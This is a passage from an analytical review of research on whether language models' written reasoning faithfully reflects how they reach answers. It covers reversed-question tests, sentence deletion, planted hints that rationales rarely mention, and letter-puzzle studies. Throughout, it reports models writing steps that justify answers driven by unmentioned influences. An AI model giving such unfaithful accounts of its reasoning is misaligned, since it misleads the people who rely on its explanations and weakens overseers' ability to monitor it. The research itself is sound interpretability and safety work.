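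- Omission: the rationale did real work but leaves out something else that affected the answer. On an exam question, a model rules out two options by sound argument, then prefers A to B because a note in the prompt says that a professor chose A. The rationale doesn't mention the note.

A model can bypass its written steps even when they come before the answer because, as Lanham and colleagues point out, that order doesn't make the steps the cause of the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements for a faithful rationale: it must determine the answer, the model must use it, and it must include whatever in the prompt matters. These requirements are logically independent, so a test for one failure can miss the others.

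| Experiment | Can detect | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the stated answer with the steps | Mismatch | Bypass and omission |
| Truncating, corrupting or scrambling the model's own rationale | Bypass | Omission |
| Adding a hint to the prompt, or reversing the question | An influence that the rationale doesn't mention | Whether the steps also did any work |
| Shuffling the demonstrations | Mismatch, if someone reads the responses | Bypass and omission |

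Shuffled demonstrations can't establish a bypass, because testing for one requires changing the model's own rationale while keeping the prompt the same. They come closer to revealing an omission, since a fall in accuracy shows that the demonstrations affected the answer. But researchers would also have to check whether the rationales mention that influence, and the result would apply only to the fault they had introduced.

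### The illusion argument

The worry about written reasoning can be set out as a short argument:

1. Readers take the written steps as the basis of the answer.
2. In some cases, the answer doesn't depend on those steps.
3. Therefore, the steps can create trust that isn't warranted.

The argument also relies on readers being unable to tell which cases these are, and it does not distinguish trust in the answer from trust in the explanation. If a model has memorized the answer 39 and then writes a correct solution, a reader who checks the solution is right to accept 39 and is wrong only about how the model got it.

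Researchers often rely on the first premise, that rationales reflect the model's actual computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on this premise. Among medical papers, the share was 14 out of 35. The paper's first version, from July 2025, put the overall share at almost 25%.

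User studies suggest that rationales make people more likely to accept a model's answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged more answers to be correct when they saw the model's reasoning. When they saw a summary of the reasoning, they accepted 58.5% of the answers. Of the answers they accepted, 43.6% were wrong, though this figure partly reflects how many wrong answers the study included. Explanations that gave points both for and against the answer produced the least false trust. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when rationales contained errors, people's trust closely followed whether they agreed with the answer (a correlation of 0.82). This may partly be because people who miss an error are also more likely to agree with the answer.

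Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can see which steps matter. They removed earlier sentences from rationales for GSM8K problems, one at a time, and checked whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a later point. Eighty people tried to pick the influential sentence out of four and were right 29% of the time, against 25% by chance. The task was odd, though. In the printed example, the right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because removing it changed what the model wrote next. A reader who chose the sentence containing the numbers would have been marked wrong, but might still have understood what the final answer depended on.

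### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for evidence of the second premise in ordinary prompts, without hints or edited rationales. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the question. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126.

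The full test had 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean toward yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. Earlier versions of the study, which included more of the ambiguous questions, reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%.

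Most of these rationales support their own answers, but something they don't mention must have biased those answers. The models' internal activity partly revealed this bias before they had written any steps. That fits a bypass, in which the model writes steps to justify an answer it was already likely to give.

Many of the cases could equally be omissions. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the models changed a fact, such as a film's release date, but not the kind of argument. If a bias alters the date a model recalls, and the model then compares the dates it wrote, its answer depends on the rationale. Editing the date would show whether the answer depends on it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording may affect what a model recalls. But differences in recall can't explain the roughly 18% of pairs in which only the argument changed.

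They also found unsupported steps behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem was to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one pair of values, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n above 1. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the rationale doesn't establish it. In all three pairs of models tested, the one with reasoning training took fewer unsupported steps.

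### Answers that survive broken reasoning

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to spoil a model's rationale without changing its answer. They inserted stray tokens into the question, chosen to disrupt the reasoning as much as possible. Averaged over three sets of questions, the five open models kept a correct answer but gave faulty reasoning in 3.7% to 13.7% of cases.

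This is weak evidence about whether answers normally depend on rationales, because the models had to answer first and explain afterwards, so their answers couldn't have depended on the rationales. The answers weren't especially robust either, since the same edits turned 30% to 50% of the originally correct answers into wrong ones.

In the paper's main example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the model answers 16. After the edit, its explanation counts the stray text "Amps-bal" as a fourth child with 2 balloons and reaches 18. The explanation then includes a remark that this doesn't match the model's answer, so a reader would easily notice the mismatch.

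### Deleting one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty looked for bypasses in 16 commercial models. They deleted one sentence at a time from a finished rationale and checked whether the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to recover the answer. Some of the results for film-review sentiment and GSM8K follow.

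| Model | Sentiment: deletions that changed the answer | Sentiment: single sentences that were enough | GSM8K: deletions that changed the answer | GSM8K: single sentences that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
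| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call a rationale genuine if it raises accuracy and its individual sentences matter, and decorative if neither is true. They call it scaffolding if it raises accuracy but hardly any single sentence matters. Their main example of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K, where writing steps raises accuracy by 94 points.

A sentence can contribute to the answer even if deleting it wouldn't change the answer. If "32 + 42 = 74" is deleted from Leah's rationale, the next line, 74 − 35 = 39, still contains the answer. Basu and Chakraborty's reply to this fails. They argue that a model with k separate routes to the answer would lose at most one in k of them with each deletion, and they calculate that GPT-5.4 would need an absurd 1,000 routes to judge a film review. But two routes could bring the score down to zero, because if either is enough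 by itself, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact and the answer never changes.

The highest scores are doubtful too. The sentiment task has only two answers, so a model guessing from one sentence should match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Most of those responses probably contained no usable answer, and the same fault may have inflated the 88.3%. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on sentiment without a rationale, and 0% under stricter format instructions. A model that didn't understand the reviews at all would have scored far higher by guessing, yet Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi-K2.5 can't do the task without writing steps.

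Calling a rationale "decorative" is most convincing when the model does just as well without one. On sentiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus were slightly more accurate when they answered directly, and deleting parts of the rationale rarely changed their answers.

### Hints that the rationale leaves out

Deleting sentences from a rationale can't reveal an influence that the rationale never mentioned. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions by planting hints, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Reasoning for No Reason* describes. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen A, while others were improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed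 by the supposed answer. When a model gave the hinted answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether the rationale mentioned the hint.

When the hint seemed to have influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationales mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. One type of hint was a few-shot prompt that marked the desired answers with a symbol. Altered demonstrations can therefore reveal that a rationale leaves out something that influenced the answer, provided that researchers also check whether the rationale mentions the alteration.

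The low rates don't show whether the written steps affected the answer. The hints gave away an answer that a model could simply repeat, so some of these cases may be bypasses. Barez and colleagues describe a bypass that other researchers traced inside a model. The prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4, and the model worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce it.

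The rates also depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models were much more likely than other models to describe the cues that influenced them. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Because the rates vary this much, neither 25% nor 39% is a general estimate of the share of rationales that are honest.

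### Are rationales explanations?

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a rationale alone doesn't adequately explain an answer. They think an adequate explanation must describe the causally important factors and how these led to the answer, but not every internal computation. They suspect that the design of current models makes this difficult, because a model computes many things in parallel, while the text presents one sequence of steps. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for numbers of roughly that size, but when asked how, it described carrying digits. It gave that description after answering, so the example is weaker evidence about steps that a model writes before answering.

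The main reply is that on hard tasks, the rationale is part of the computation. DeepSeek-V3.1 could answer AIME problems immediately only when it had its rationale to read. A model that needs its rationale to get the answer must be using it, although the model may still leave something out. Barez and colleagues accept that rationales can be necessary, and want researchers to test for this task by task.

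Results in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) support the reply. Jia and Mu put an error into one step of correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, removed everything after it, and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, where the model's original accuracy was lowest. The kind of error differed between these tests, but the trend held when Jia and Mu used only numerical errors. On multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, the rate was 64.5%.

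Gemma may have corrected the altered step on easy tasks and still needed the others, so Jia and Mu go too far in calling those rationales decorative. In Garcia's tests, models of similar size solved hardly any GSM8K problems without a rationale. On a hard problem, a model may follow an error because it can't recognize the mistake. The trend therefore reflects both how much the model depends on its steps and how well it can repair them.

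In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied rationales without planting errors in them. They stopped Qwen3 models after each step of a rationale, generated 50 continuations, and measured how often the continuations reached the original answer. Nearly every response on AIME had at least one step that clearly changed this rate, but fewer responses on GSM8K did.

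The text gave only limited clues to which steps these were, so a rationale can be necessary and still be a poor guide to which of its steps mattered. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that there might be a mistake. The first check changed nothing, but the second exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from 52% to 94%. Other language models, when used to pick out the important steps, did somewhat better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data allowed.

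Du and colleagues also report that larger models and reasoning models mostly gained on problems that were "effectively solved before the response begins". They infer this from the high probability of a correct answer at the first step, but a high probability there doesn't show that the problem was already solved. The imaginary calculator from the first section would also start near 100%, although its answer depends entirely on what it writes.

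### Is the reasoning a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly that step-by-step reasoning largely imitates patterns in the training data and breaks down outside them. They trained small models on letter puzzles with two operations. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The models were right 100% of the time on combinations they had seen in training, but only 0.01% on new combinations of familiar operations.

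Some failures look like mismatches between the written reasoning and the answer. Models that had never applied the alphabet shift twice in a row always wrote the intermediate step correctly but almost never gave the right answer. They seem to have made the first shift and then applied the wrong operation.

In other tests, the intermediate step was always wrong and the answer always right, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the two operations give the same result in either order (CCYRN for APPLE), so a model that does them in the opposite order would write a different intermediate step from the one requested and still derive its answer properly.

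Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, using only these puzzles. They found similar trends after training Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the puzzles, but acknowledge that an artificial task can't capture the variety of natural language. The models also learned an unfamiliar combination quickly once about 0.015% of the training data included it. Failure on unfamiliar problems also doesn't show whether an answer depends on its rationale.

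In a well-known everyday example, reported in The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, a Gemini model was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. It correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the founding fell in a normal year. GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved the problem when the reporter tried it, so this mistake wasn't a fixed limit of the technology, but one attempt can't show that newer models never make such mistakes.

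In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language, and a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. If the proof passes, it supports its conclusion, so a mismatch is completely ruled out. The check doesn't show what led the model to that conclusion, though. The model might have remembered the result, or taken it from a hint in the prompt, and only then looked for a proof. That history doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to someone who reads the proof to predict how the model will handle its next problem.
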